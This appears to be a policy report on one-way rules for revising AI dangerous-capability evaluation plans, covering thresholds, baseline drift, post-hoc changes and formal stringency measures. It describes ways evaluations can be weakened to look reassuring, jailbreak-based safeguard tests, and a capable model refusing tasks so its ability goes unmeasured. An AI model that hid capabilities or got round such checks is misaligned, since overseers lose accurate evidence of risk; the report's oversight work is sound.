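# One-way rules for revising AI evaluation plans: free to tighten, reviewed to loosen

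## What an evaluation plan contains and why it gets revised

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. Many leading AI developers have committed to running such evaluations regularly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, traces these commitments to the companies' own policies, pledges to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Testers can't let an amateur try to build a weapon with a model's help, so they usually test indirectly, using proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of checking whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice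 test on synthesising a pathogen.

An evaluation plan is a written agreement, made before testing, between an AI developer and an outside reviewer, such as a government institute. It states which hazards the developer will test for, which tests it will use, how hard it will test, and what results will trigger action. Plans eventually need to change, so the two parties also need a rule for revising them. One option is a one-way rule, or ratchet, under which the developer may tighten the plan freely but must obtain independent review before loosening it.

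### The six parts of a plan

An evaluation plan has to specify hazards, tests, elicitation, thresholds, a decision rule and a schedule. Most of these already appear in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish to explain how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. The research organisation METR compared twelve of these frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. This report uses an invented plan, "the example plan", to show each part in its simplest form.

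| Part | The example plan (invented) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | People use the model to attack computer networks |
| Tests | 50 hacking tasks |
| Elicitation | One attempt at each task |
| Threshold | 20% of tasks solved, which is 10 of the 50 |
| Decision rule | At 20% or more, no release until the developer has strengthened its safeguards |
| Schedule | Once, before release |

An evaluation plan starts with hazards because they determine what is worth testing. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) consider a decision maker who must allow or refuse the release of a model that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. They narrow the hazard to insiders, who already work at the site and know its network. The evaluation then no longer needs to test skill at scouting the target from outside, and instead measures the ability to move between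 machines inside the network.

The tests are the tasks the model attempts. In cyber evaluations they are often capture-the-flag challenges, a format taken from hacking competitions. The model must find a piece of text hidden in a target system, and finding it proves success, so scoring can be automatic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, described its extensive use of the format in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). The 50 tasks in the example plan are capture-the-flag challenges.

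Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts, a larger computing budget or further training. Its effect can be large. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised benchmark scores to the level of significantly larger models. In the example plan, suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 5 of the 50 tasks, well under the threshold. With five attempts per task, its chance of solving each task at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so it will solve about 20.

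A threshold is the score at which a test raises an alarm, and an alarm is a result that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Safety frameworks mostly describe danger in words, so a score has to stand in for the description. OpenAI's framework, for instance, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological threats. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets the threshold for cyberattacks at solving, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Gekker and colleagues add the condition that experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

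The decision rule specifies what action follows from the results. In the example plan, the action depends on a single score, but a rule can combine several kinds of evidence. McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample text in which a fictional developer tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk category if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that attackers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts; another is that over half of an expert panel wants stronger protections. A rule can also leave the overall judgement to experts, as Gekker and colleagues assume in their case. This is sensible when the evidence is hard to combine, though it leaves more room for dispute after the results are known.

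Finally, the plan sets a schedule, because developers cannot run full evaluations constantly. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR excerpted in December 2025 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (a measure of the scale of training) of the last model given one, or when six months of improvements in finetuning and elicitation had accumulated. The European code of practice requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests at trigger points along the way.

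### Capability tests and safeguard tests

The example plan contains only a capability test, which measures whether a model can do something dangerous. Failure on this test is reassuring, because a model that solves 3 of the 50 tasks looks less dangerous than one that solves 30. A safeguard test measures whether protections hold under attack, so failure there is worrying. METR's template includes a safeguard test for chemical and biological weapons. Before release, the developer must verify that testers cannot, in thousands of hours of attacks, find a universal jailbreak, which is a general method of getting around the model's safeguards.

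Whether lowering a threshold tightens or loosens a plan also depends on what the threshold measures. xAI's framework allowed a model's release only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, which means it had to leave more than 95% unanswered. Lowering that 95% would loosen the plan, whereas lowering the example plan's 20% would tighten it.

Confusing the two kinds of test can make a model look safer than it is. A model that refuses a hacking task gets the same score as one that cannot do it, but an attacker who later jailbreaks the first model can use the ability that the test missed. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state which safeguards were active in each evaluation and whether the testers tried to get past them.

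A properly run test can produce a reassuring result that means little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much one learns when a model gives no harmful answer to any of 520 adversarial prompts. The calculation compares a riskier model, which gives a harmful answer with probability *p* per prompt, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. If the prompts are roughly independent, the clean result multiplies the odds of facing the riskier model by ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2))⁵²⁰. This cuts the odds by a factor of about 14 when *p* is 1 in 100, but by a factor of only 1.3 when *p* is 1 in 1,000, which is close to no evidence. The number of tests in a plan therefore matters as much as the threshold, and a developer can weaken a test by shortening it, even if the threshold stays the same.

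### Why the parties agree the plan before the results

Suppose the developer runs the example plan and the model solves 11 of the 50 tasks, or 22%, which triggers an alarm. The developer then goes back over the tasks and finds that two of the solved ones are unrealistically easy. Without them the score is 9 of 48, or 18.75%, which doesn't trigger an alarm. The two tasks may well have been poor, but an outsider cannot tell whether the developer would have looked for poor tasks if the model had solved only 8. Nobody checked the unsolved tasks for ones that were unfairly hard, either.

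Other parts of the plan leave similar room for discretion. Kaur points out that changing the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling changes the measured rate of harm even when the model stays the same. Developers have a motive to use this discretion, because they lose time and money when an evaluation raises an alarm. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, lists ways a commercial developer could make its system look good, such as reporting only the benchmarks on which it does well or picking the most favourable metric after the fact.

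It is hard to say how often this happens in safety testing. McCaslin and colleagues describe one selective practice there, which is publishing results only from models with safeguards already applied. Their other cases, such as companies testing several variants of a model to suit a particular benchmark, come from ordinary performance comparisons, and they suggest that the same behaviour might arise in safety testing in future. The argument for early agreement therefore rests mostly on incentives and on the record of other fields. Carro and colleagues recount that drug developers frequently hid or played down evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. Most jurisdictions now require developers to register a trial's methods and analysis plan, and to get a regulator's approval, before the trial begins.

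Proposals for AI also favour setting the terms of an evaluation in advance. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question on whether evaluators stated their scope, methods and choice of tasks in advance "rather than retrofitting explanations after results". UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it eventually aimed to define beforehand which results would count as above a threshold. Gekker and colleagues accept that people will disagree over thresholds, but would much rather have that disagreement at the design stage than when a release depends on the outcome.

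### Why plans change all the same

An evaluation plan that nobody could change would soon stop working, because evaluation methods are still new. NIST, the American standards agency, requested comments by March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates.

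One ordinary reason to revise a plan is saturation, which happens when new models score so well on a test that it no longer separates a worrying model from a very worrying one. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. If the example plan used tasks at that level, its alarm would have gone from never triggering to always triggering over the same period. The developer might then propose harder tasks or a higher threshold, and could describe either change as an update. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic.

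Tests also turn out to be faulty, and repairing them can raise or lower a score. If a task and its solution were in a model's training data, the model may recall the answer, and the score then overstates the model's ability to find new weaknesses in software. A broken test environment makes a capable model look weak.

Elicitation improves after the parties have signed the plan. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do in real use, and UK AISI considers third parties' release of new agent software one reason to test a model again. A test that gives the model one attempt per task may therefore become a poor imitation of an attacker within a year.

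Finally, developers change which hazards their plans cover. Between the March and December 2025 editions of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic added cyber operations to its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, and OpenAI dropped persuasion.

### Three rules for changing a plan

Some of these revisions make a plan stricter and others make it weaker, and there are often good reasons for both. The parties can choose among three rules for handling revisions.

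| Change rule | To tighten the plan | To loosen the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Free revision | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| Review of every change | Reviewer must approve | Reviewer must approve |
| One-way rule | Developer decides | Reviewer must approve |

A developer can revise its plan freely and still disclose the changes. Carro and colleagues want plans that are "not carved in stone, but pre-registered", with every departure documented and justified. McCaslin and colleagues also let a developer change its interpretation after registering it, provided it discloses the change. In science, disclosure is often enough, because readers can take their time deciding whether to discount a finding. They have less time when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. By the time outsiders learn that the threshold went from 20% to 30%, the model may already be in use, and if the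 developer has published the model's weights, it often cannot take them back.

Reviewing every change closes that gap but delays improvements to the plan. Reviewers are few and schedules are tight; McCaslin and colleagues note that in past releases some teams had only days, or even hours, to consider results before deployment. A developer on such a schedule who discovers a better way to elicit hacking skills would have to wait for permission to use it. Leaving the weaker test in place would be easier, so a rule meant to protect the plan could keep it out of date.

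The one-way rule requires review where the developer's interest and the public's are most likely to conflict. A looser plan raises fewer alarms, which saves the developer delay and expense, but the public bears much of the harm if a dangerous model gets through. A reviewer without that conflict of interest is useful here. When the developer tightens the plan, it bears most of the added delay and expense itself, so it has little reason to do so lightly. However, Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations can hold back useful models and erode the trust that people will need to place in a later, justified alarm. A developer might also tighten for show. These drawbacks are real but seem smaller than the risk of unreviewed loosening, and the developer can still ask the reviewer for permission to undo a tightening that proves excessive.

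The arrangement works only if the parties can tell a tightening from a loosening. Cutting the example plan's threshold from 20% to 15% and changing nothing else is clearly a tightening. Replacing its 50 tasks with 40 harder ones at the same threshold could be either. The parties need an exact definition of "more stringent" to classify such cases.

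## How a one-way change rule works, step by step

Under a one-way rule, the developer describes each change to an evaluation plan and compares the new plan with the baseline plan, the last version the reviewer approved. It classifies the change as a tightening, a loosening or unclear, then either adopts the change or sends it for review, and records what it did.

Nobody appears to have published a one-way change rule for AI evaluation plans, though American nuclear operators follow one for their emergency plans. One reason for the gap may be that few evaluators fix a plan in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

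The closest AI proposal is *ARC-2* (2026), which deals with the permissions of an AI system already in use. Under its "Asymmetry Principle", permissions shrink automatically when monitoring confirms that the system has drifted, but expand only after human review. A long run of good results only makes the system eligible for review, and an oversight body must then confirm that the improvement is genuine and will generalise. The justification is much the same as for a one-way rule, because granting permissions by mistake can cause irreversible harm, while too much caution causes only some delay.

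Templates for developers use the same process for changes that make a policy stricter and changes that make it weaker. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a committee approves every update, including changes to benchmarks and threshold scores, at least two weeks before the developer adopts it.

Suppose the developer wants to revise the example plan, which gives a model one attempt at each of 50 hacking tasks and raises an alarm at 20%. The developer proposes two attempts per task and a threshold of 40%, explaining that the higher threshold matches the doubled number of attempts.

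### Describing the change

The developer compares the old and new wording and splits the proposal into separate changes. This proposal raises the number of attempts from one to two and the threshold from 20% to 40%.

A summary of the developer's aims is a poor substitute for the wording. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework had defined a threshold for automated AI research as a substantial acceleration over 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as its example. The revised version referred only to "historical rates" and gave no figure, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Someone who read only the announcement would probably assume that the threshold had become more precise, and would have to compare the two versions to notice the missing number.

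This step fails when the developer leaves out a change, perhaps because it considers the change routine. A marked-up copy of the whole plan prevents most omissions, but it can't show a change to something the plan never specified, such as the time limit for each task. A vague plan therefore lets the developer loosen the evaluation without editing the plan's text.

### Comparing the new plan with the baseline

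The developer could compare each change with the plan currently in force or with the last version the reviewer approved. The choice matters if the rule exempts trivial changes from review. Suppose the developer may raise the threshold by up to two percentage points, or one task in 50, without review. If it compares each change with the current plan, it can raise the threshold from 20% to 30% in five steps without review. If it compares each change with the last approved plan, the second step triggers a review because it puts the threshold four points above the approved 20%.

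This gradual weakening is baseline drift. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI company policies from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a similar "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed and add up when developers judge their own risk against that of their rivals.

US medical-device regulation helps keep small changes from adding up to a large one without review. Manufacturers must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling many kinds of device, using a submission called a 510(k). FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare each modified device with the one in their most recently cleared submission, so the baseline stays fixed until a new submission is cleared. They may make several small changes without a new submission, but they need one when the cumulative effect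 becomes significant.

The rule also has to specify whether a voluntary tightening moves the baseline. Suppose the developer lowers its threshold from 20% to 15% in January and wants to return to 20% in June. If the baseline moved to 15% in January, the return is a loosening and needs review. If the baseline stayed at 20%, the developer can return freely, because the reviewer has already accepted that plan.

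A baseline that moves up makes each improvement last, but it discourages developers from trying improvements they might regret. The FDA's draft guidance on software changes favoured the fixed baseline. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported that a manufacturer most likely needs no new submission to return a device to its last cleared specifications. For evaluation plans, though, a fixed baseline is open to abuse. The developer could advertise its 15% threshold until a model scored 18%, then go back to 20% in time to release it.

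A sensible compromise is to keep the approved version as the baseline but require any tightening to stay in place from when testing of a model begins until the developer has decided whether to release that model. At a scheduled review, the reviewer could also approve the tighter plan as the new baseline, after which the developer would need permission to undo the tightening.

### Classifying the change

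Some changes are easy to classify because they can only make alarms more likely or only make them less likely. The table applies when the developer changes only one part of a plan.

| Change | Effect on alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two attempts per task instead of one, counting a task as solved if either succeeds | The score can only rise | Tightening: free |
| Capability threshold of 15% instead of 20% | Lower scores now raise an alarm | Tightening: free |
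| Cyberattacks dropped from a plan that covers several hazards | No test can raise an alarm about cyberattacks | Loosening: review |
| Repeat tests every twelve months instead of every six | A model that becomes dangerous between tests goes unnoticed for longer | Loosening: review |

The FDA guidance uses similar reasoning for some changes to labels. A manufacturer that relabels a single-use device as reusable will probably need a new submission. The reverse change probably won't need one, because the regulator already considered the risks of a single use when it considered those of repeated use. Elsewhere the guidance is stricter than a one-way rule. Even a change meant to make a device significantly safer is likely to need a submission, partly because it can have side effects. A new sterilisation method, for example, can damage a device's materials. Changes to evaluation plans can have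 side effects too, and a switch to harder tests is the most awkward case.

Either the developer or the reviewer could classify each change as a tightening or a loosening. The developer knows the plan best and can act at once, but it has a reason to call a loosening a tightening. Having the reviewer classify everything removes that conflict of interest, but improvements then have to wait in a queue again. The queue could be long, since Zhu counted 86 material changes in a single revision of Anthropic's framework.

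The FDA lets the manufacturer decide first and requires it to keep records that investigators can demand. An evaluation plan could work the same way, with the developer classifying each change and the reviewer making spot checks. But random checks alone would be weak protection. If the reviewer checks one label in five, a developer that mislabels a single important change has an 80% chance of not being caught. It would be better to check every change to a hazard, threshold or decision rule and a sample of the rest. If a check finds a mislabelled loosening, the developer should restore the old wording and repeat any test it ran under the new one.

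Some evidence from language models suggests that people applying a fixed set of definitions could classify most changes consistently. Zhu had a model code all 710 commitments three times, recording whether each had been strengthened, weakened, removed or left unchanged, among other outcomes. The runs agreed closely, scoring 0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhu then gave fresh copies of the model the 249 commitments on which at least one run had disagreed with the existing codes on any point. Their outcome codes matched the re-examined ones 83% of the time. No human other than Zhu coded the changes, so the results show that the definitions are usable but not that the codes are correct.

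Doubtful cases should go to review by default. If they could skip review, a developer would gain by making its changes hard to understand. This default will delay some real improvements, but the developer can often avoid the wait by running the old test alongside the new one and treating an alarm on either as an alarm. The combined plan catches everything the old plan would have caught, so it counts as a tightening even if nobody can say how the two tests compare. It requires extra testing and may produce more false alarms.

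### Changes that arrive in a bundle

The proposal to double both the attempts and the threshold sounds neutral. Whether it is depends on how much a second attempt helps.

Suppose a model has the same chance *q* of solving any task on each attempt, and attempts are independent. Its expected score is *q* with one attempt and 1 − (1 − *q*)² with two. A model with *q* = 20% is right at the old threshold. With two attempts it should score 36%, or 18 of the 50 tasks, which is below the new threshold of 40%. A model would need a *q* of about 22.5% to reach 40%, so on these assumptions the package is a slight loosening.

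The package looks much worse if the model is more consistent. Suppose a model always solves the same 15 tasks and always fails the other 35. Second attempts add nothing, so it scores 30% either way, which raises an alarm under the old plan but not under the new one. Real models probably fall between these two cases, and the developer could find out where by measuring how often a second attempt succeeds after the first has failed.

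The rule should therefore apply to each part of a package separately, and any part that loosens the plan should go to review. Zhu uses the same principle in coding changes, counting a commitment as weakened if it is tightened in some ways and loosened in others. Such mixed changes seem to be common. They make up roughly one in six changes to existing commitments, judging by how much the share of weakenings falls when Zhu leaves them out.

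Changes that are harmless alone can loosen a plan together, so they also have to be judged together. Suppose the example plan expressed its threshold as 10 solved tasks. The developer restates this as 20% of tasks, which makes no difference while there are 50. It also adds 50 very hard tasks, which could only produce more alarms with the threshold still at 10. With both changes in place, a model has to solve 20 tasks to raise an alarm, so one that solves 15 of the original tasks and none of the new ones now passes. The FDA guidance asks manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and in aggregate, and a one-way rule needs both checks too. It also needs to apply them to changes made months apart, or the developer could avoid the combined check by submitting the two changes at different times.

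### Taking the free path or the review path

In the running example, the developer may adopt two attempts per task immediately. The proposed 40% threshold goes to the reviewer, and the 20% threshold stays in force until the reviewer decides. The FDA handles changes to medical devices in much the same way. If a minor change doesn't depend on one that needs clearance, the manufacturer can introduce the minor change at once, but it can't legally sell the device with the other change until the agency clears it.

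The developer may object that it wanted the second attempt only in combination with the higher threshold. It can then submit both changes for review as a package and keep using the old plan in the meantime, but it can't adopt the package until it is approved.

Developers should notify the reviewer even of changes that need no approval, so that the reviewer can catch a loosening mislabelled as a tightening early. American rules on drug and device labels offer a precedent. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2008), manufacturers can put certain label changes into effect when they submit them, before the FDA has approved them. The agency proposed to clarify that manufacturers could strengthen a warning this way only if they had new information and sufficient evidence that the product caused the problem. An evaluation plan probably needs a lighter condition, such as a sentence explaining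 why the developer expects the change to produce at least as many alarms as before, because requiring strong evidence would amount to another form of review.

### Changes made after the results are in

Dropping two easy tasks after seeing a score of 22%, as in the earlier example, is one convenient correction. A developer that can choose among several such corrections has an even better chance of removing an alarm.

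Suppose each of five equally reasonable scoring methods has an 80% chance of raising an alarm about a dangerous model. If the developer can try all five and keep the most favourable result, an alarm remains only when all five methods raise one. If the results were independent, that would happen 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Results from the same test would tend to agree, so the real drop would be smaller, but keeping the most favourable result never makes an alarm more likely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the choice of scoring method could create or even reverse an apparent safety finding.

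A stricter rule should therefore apply once the developer runs any part of the test on the model or an earlier version of it. Every change then needs review unless it can only add alarms. Removing two suspiciously easy tasks would need review, but fixing a crash that had stopped the model from attempting some tasks wouldn't, because the fix can only raise the score. *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, a guide for researchers, supports this distinction by arguing that departures from a plan can raise or lower a test's severity, meaning the probability that the test would have exposed a problem if there was one.

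When the reviewer considers a late change, it can ask for the score under both versions of the plan. *Safety Under Scaffolding* recommends a broader check called specification curve analysis, in which researchers list the plausible ways to analyse the data and see whether the conclusion holds across them. If a worrying result disappears under only one of ten reasonable methods, it should probably stand.

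All of this depends on knowing when the developer first saw results, which software can help establish. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a program blocked any experiment whose protocol didn't exactly match the version the researchers had committed beforehand. The logs in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) include the version of the test that produced them, so faking the order of events would require fabricating hours of model output. Neither method would stop a developer from running the tests privately, learning that its next model scores 22%, and then proposing a 25% threshold as a routine update. The reviewer would need access to the developer's records of all its test runs to catch that.

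### Recording and reporting

Each change needs its own entry in a log that the developer can add to but not rewrite. For the running example, the entries might look like this.

| | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old wording | One attempt per task | Alarm at 20% |
| New wording | Two attempts per task; either success counts | Alarm at 40% |
| Direction | Tightening | Loosening |
| Results already seen? | No | No |
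| Reason | Attackers can try again | More attempts produce higher scores |
| Status | In force | Under review; 20% still applies |

Developers' current accounts of their changes are much less complete. Across eight revisions for which developers published some account, Zhu found that readers could not fully identify 64% of material changes from that account. The figure was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy helps, but the one that Zhu traced in full left the direction of two of the five changes unstated.

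Good intentions are unlikely to be enough to get every change recorded. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, reports that researchers rarely follow their registered plans perfectly and that most departures are reported unsystematically or not at all. The honesty study set a penalty for unreported changes, "silent deviation voids the gate", where the gate is the decision document its researchers had committed to before reading the results. Under an equivalent rule in an evaluation plan, a reassuring result couldn't justify releasing the model if it was obtained under an unrecorded change.

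The reviewer should also keep its own copy of the approved plan. Zhu points out that auditors who work only from the current text use a baseline that includes every silent change.

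## Defining "more stringent"

The developer and the reviewer have different interests, so they need a definition of "more stringent" that both will apply the same way. Evaluation plans allow a more exact definition than the ones used in the one-way rules for nuclear emergency plans and climate pledges, described later, because each test either raises an alarm or doesn't, and the parties can compare the alarms that two plans would raise.

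### Comparing alarms model by model

Assume for now that a given model always gets the same score. Plan B is at least as stringent as plan A if every model that triggers an alarm under A also triggers one under B. Lowering the example plan's threshold from 20% to 15% meets this definition, because any model that solves at least 10 of the 50 tasks also solves at least 8. Raising the threshold to 30% doesn't, because a model that solves 12 tasks would no longer trigger an alarm.

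"Every model" has to include models that nobody has built yet. Suppose a plan covers hacking and biology, and no model has ever triggered the biology alarm. Dropping the biology test wouldn't change the outcome for any existing model, but it would still loosen the plan.

The definition suits plans that change often. If plan C is at least as stringent as B, and B is at least as stringent as A, then C is at least as stringent as A. A developer can therefore make any number of revisions that each meet the definition without ending up with a plan less stringent than the baseline.

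### Allowing for chance

Language models usually produce their answers partly at random, so real scores vary between runs and the definition has to compare probabilities. Let *a*(*d*) be the probability that plan A raises an alarm about a model with danger level *d*, and let *b*(*d*) be the same probability for plan B. Plan B is at least as stringent as plan A if *b*(*d*) ≥ *a*(*d*) at every danger level.

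The table applies this to the example plan and two possible revisions. Here, the level of danger is a model's chance of solving any one task, assuming that the tasks are equally hard and the results independent.

| Model's chance of solving each task | Example plan: alarm at 10 of 50 | Lower threshold: alarm at 8 of 50 | Shorter test: alarm at 5 of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| 20% | 56% | 81% | 58% |
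| 30% | 96% | 99% | 91% |

The lower threshold makes an alarm more likely in every row, so it is a tightening. The shorter test keeps the threshold at 20% but halves the number of tasks, so luck affects the result more. It raises more alarms about weak models and fewer about strong ones, so neither plan is at least as stringent as the other. The change would go to review as unclear.

That may seem too generous to the shorter test, since missing a strong model matters more than a false alarm about a weak one. The parties could instead compare alarm probabilities only for models they consider dangerous. If they set the threshold at a 30% success rate, the shorter test would count as a loosening, and the developer could remove false alarms about models below the threshold without review. But the parties would first have to agree on the threshold, and the developer would benefit from a high one.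 Comparing plans at every level avoids that dispute but sends more changes to review.

### Plans that cannot be ranked

Plans that test different skills are often incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as stringent as the other. Replacing a hacking test with a biology test, for example, would probably make the plan more likely to catch a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology, but less likely to catch one that is dangerous only because it can hack.

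Averaging can produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on a guess about future models. Suppose the hacking test catches 90% of models that are dangerous at hacking and 10% of those that are dangerous at biology, while the biology test catches 10% of the first kind and 80% of the second. If the two kinds are equally common, the hacking test catches more dangerous models, by 50% to 45%. If two-thirds are dangerous at biology, the biology test catches more, by 57% to 37%. A developer could defend either ranking by choosing a forecast that supports it.

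Incomparable plans are also very common in principle. If all possible models are sorted into ten types, and a plan is any list of types that raise an alarm, there are 1,024 plans, and one is at least as stringent as the other in only about 11% of pairs. Actual revisions should be comparable to the original more often, because developers usually edit a plan instead of writing an unrelated one. Still, a definition that ranked every pair would have to include some judgement about which dangers matter more.

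Some plans have no fixed alarm probabilities to compare. If the decision rule leaves the overall judgement to an expert panel, the chance of an alarm depends on who sits on the panel and how they judge the evidence at the time. Replacing a numerical threshold with such a panel is therefore an unclear change, even if the experts are likely to be strict.

### More alarms can mean less information

The most stringent plan raises an alarm about every model. The developer could produce one by setting the example plan's threshold at zero tasks. This plan would flag every dangerous model, but its alarms would be uninformative because they would sound whatever the model could do. The least stringent plan never raises an alarm and is equally uninformative.

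Less extreme plans can have the same problem. Suppose plan A raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, while plan B does so for 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. Plan B is more stringent because it is more likely to raise an alarm in both cases. The table shows the expected results for 100 dangerous models and 100 safe ones, assuming a model is equally likely to be either before testing.

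| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 10 |
| Safe models that pass | 90 | 40 |
| Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | 20 in 110, or 18% | 10 in 50, or 20% |
| Chance that a model that raises an alarm is dangerous | 80 in 90, or 89% | 90 in 150, or 60% |

Plan B lets through half as many dangerous models as plan A, but a model that passes plan B is slightly more likely to be dangerous, because plan B also stops most of the safe models. Dangerous models therefore make up a larger share of the few that pass. Different prior odds would change the percentages, but plan B's would still be higher. If only one model in ten were dangerous, 2.4% of the models that pass plan A would be dangerous, compared with 2.7% for plan B.

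Someone deciding whether to trust a particular model that has passed should prefer plan A. Someone who wants fewer dangerous models to reach the public has a reason to prefer plan B, if developers act on its alarms. The parties therefore have to decide what a tightening should achieve. Two alternatives to counting alarms come from statistics and philosophy.

### Informativeness

The first alternative is to let developers make any change that gives more informative test results. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) starts with two properties that any measure of informativeness should have: adding noise to a signal makes it less informative, and seeing two signals is more informative than seeing only one of them.

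The statistician David Blackwell developed a comparison with both properties. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes two equivalent ways to state it. One experiment is more informative than another if it is worth more in every decision that might depend on the result, or if someone could reproduce the second experiment by adding noise to the results of the first, which economists call garbling.

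When there are only two possibilities, such as dangerous and safe, Blackwell, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), showed that the comparison depends only on the two error rates. That makes plans A and B easy to check. Someone who had only plan A could imitate plan B with a random number generator. Whenever plan A raised an alarm, they would keep it 98.6% of the time. Whenever plan A passed a model, they would raise an alarm anyway 55.7% of the time. The resulting alarm rates match plan B's:

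- Dangerous models: 0.986 × 80% + 0.557 × 20% ≈ 90%
- Safe models: 0.986 × 10% + 0.557 × 90% ≈ 60%

Plan B is therefore equivalent to plan A with added noise. It is more stringent but less informative. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that adding noise, or garbling, can only pull beliefs back towards where they started. From a starting point of 50%, plan A moves beliefs to 18% after a pass or 89% after an alarm, while plan B moves them only to 20% or 60%.

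Suppose delaying a safe model counts as a loss of 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one as a loss of *L* units. For the 200 models in the table, the total loss is 20*L* + 10 under plan A and 10*L* + 60 under plan B, so plan B's is lower once *L* exceeds 5. Stopping all 200 models gives a loss of 100, which is lower than plan B's once *L* exceeds 4. Anyone worried enough about dangerous models to prefer plan B to plan A would therefore do better still by stopping every model.

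This argument assumes that the decision maker can choose how to respond to the results. But an evaluation plan fixes the response in advance, and nobody is likely to agree to stop every model. If the only choice is between plans A and B, plan B still stops ten more of the dangerous models.

Informativeness would also be a poor test for which changes need no review. If the developer publishes a model's exact score of 22%, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removes no information. The developer could therefore raise it without review, even though a model that would have needed stronger safeguards could then be released without them. The developer could also replace plan B with plan A without review, which would double the number of dangerous models that pass.

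If the developer reports only whether there was an alarm, the comparison has the opposite fault. Lowering the example plan's threshold from 20% to 15% catches more strong models but also stops more weak ones, and neither version is a garbled form of the other. The change would therefore go to review, even though it is one of the simplest possible ways to tighten the plan.

Researchers have developed orders that rank more pairs than Blackwell's does. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) represents garbling as a table of probabilities, then relaxes some of the restrictions on that table. The resulting order agrees with Blackwell's wherever his gives a ranking. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) discusses the Lehmann order, which applies when higher states call for higher actions. This condition seems to fit AI, since more dangerous models call for stronger safeguards. The order also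 requires higher scores to indicate greater danger throughout the range. Evaluations can fail this second condition, because a very capable model that refuses hacking tasks would score near zero.

Ranking individual tests can also give a different answer from ranking whole plans. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back* (2019) reports that a more informative experiment stays more informative when the same independent experiment is added to both. Replacing one test with a more informative one would therefore improve the whole set of results, provided the other tests are independent of both. But two tests that are incomparable on their own can become comparable when the same third test is added to each. A reviewer who looks at each test separately might therefore delay a replacement that improves the plan as a whole.

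### Severity

The other option is to let developers make any change that doesn't reduce a test's severity. The philosopher Deborah Mayo explains the idea through significance tests in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on her blog, Error Statistics. A claim passes a severe test if the test would very probably have produced a less favourable result had the claim been false.

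When a model passes an evaluation, the claim is that it isn't dangerous. The severity of that pass depends on how often the plan raises an alarm about dangerous models. Plan B does better on this measure, at 90% to plan A's 80%. When a plan raises an alarm, the claim is that the model is dangerous, and severity depends on how often safe models pass, which is 90% of the time under plan A and 40% under plan B. A plan that always raises an alarm scores zero on this second measure. Severity can therefore expose an uninformative plan, but only if the reviewer examines alarms as well as passes.

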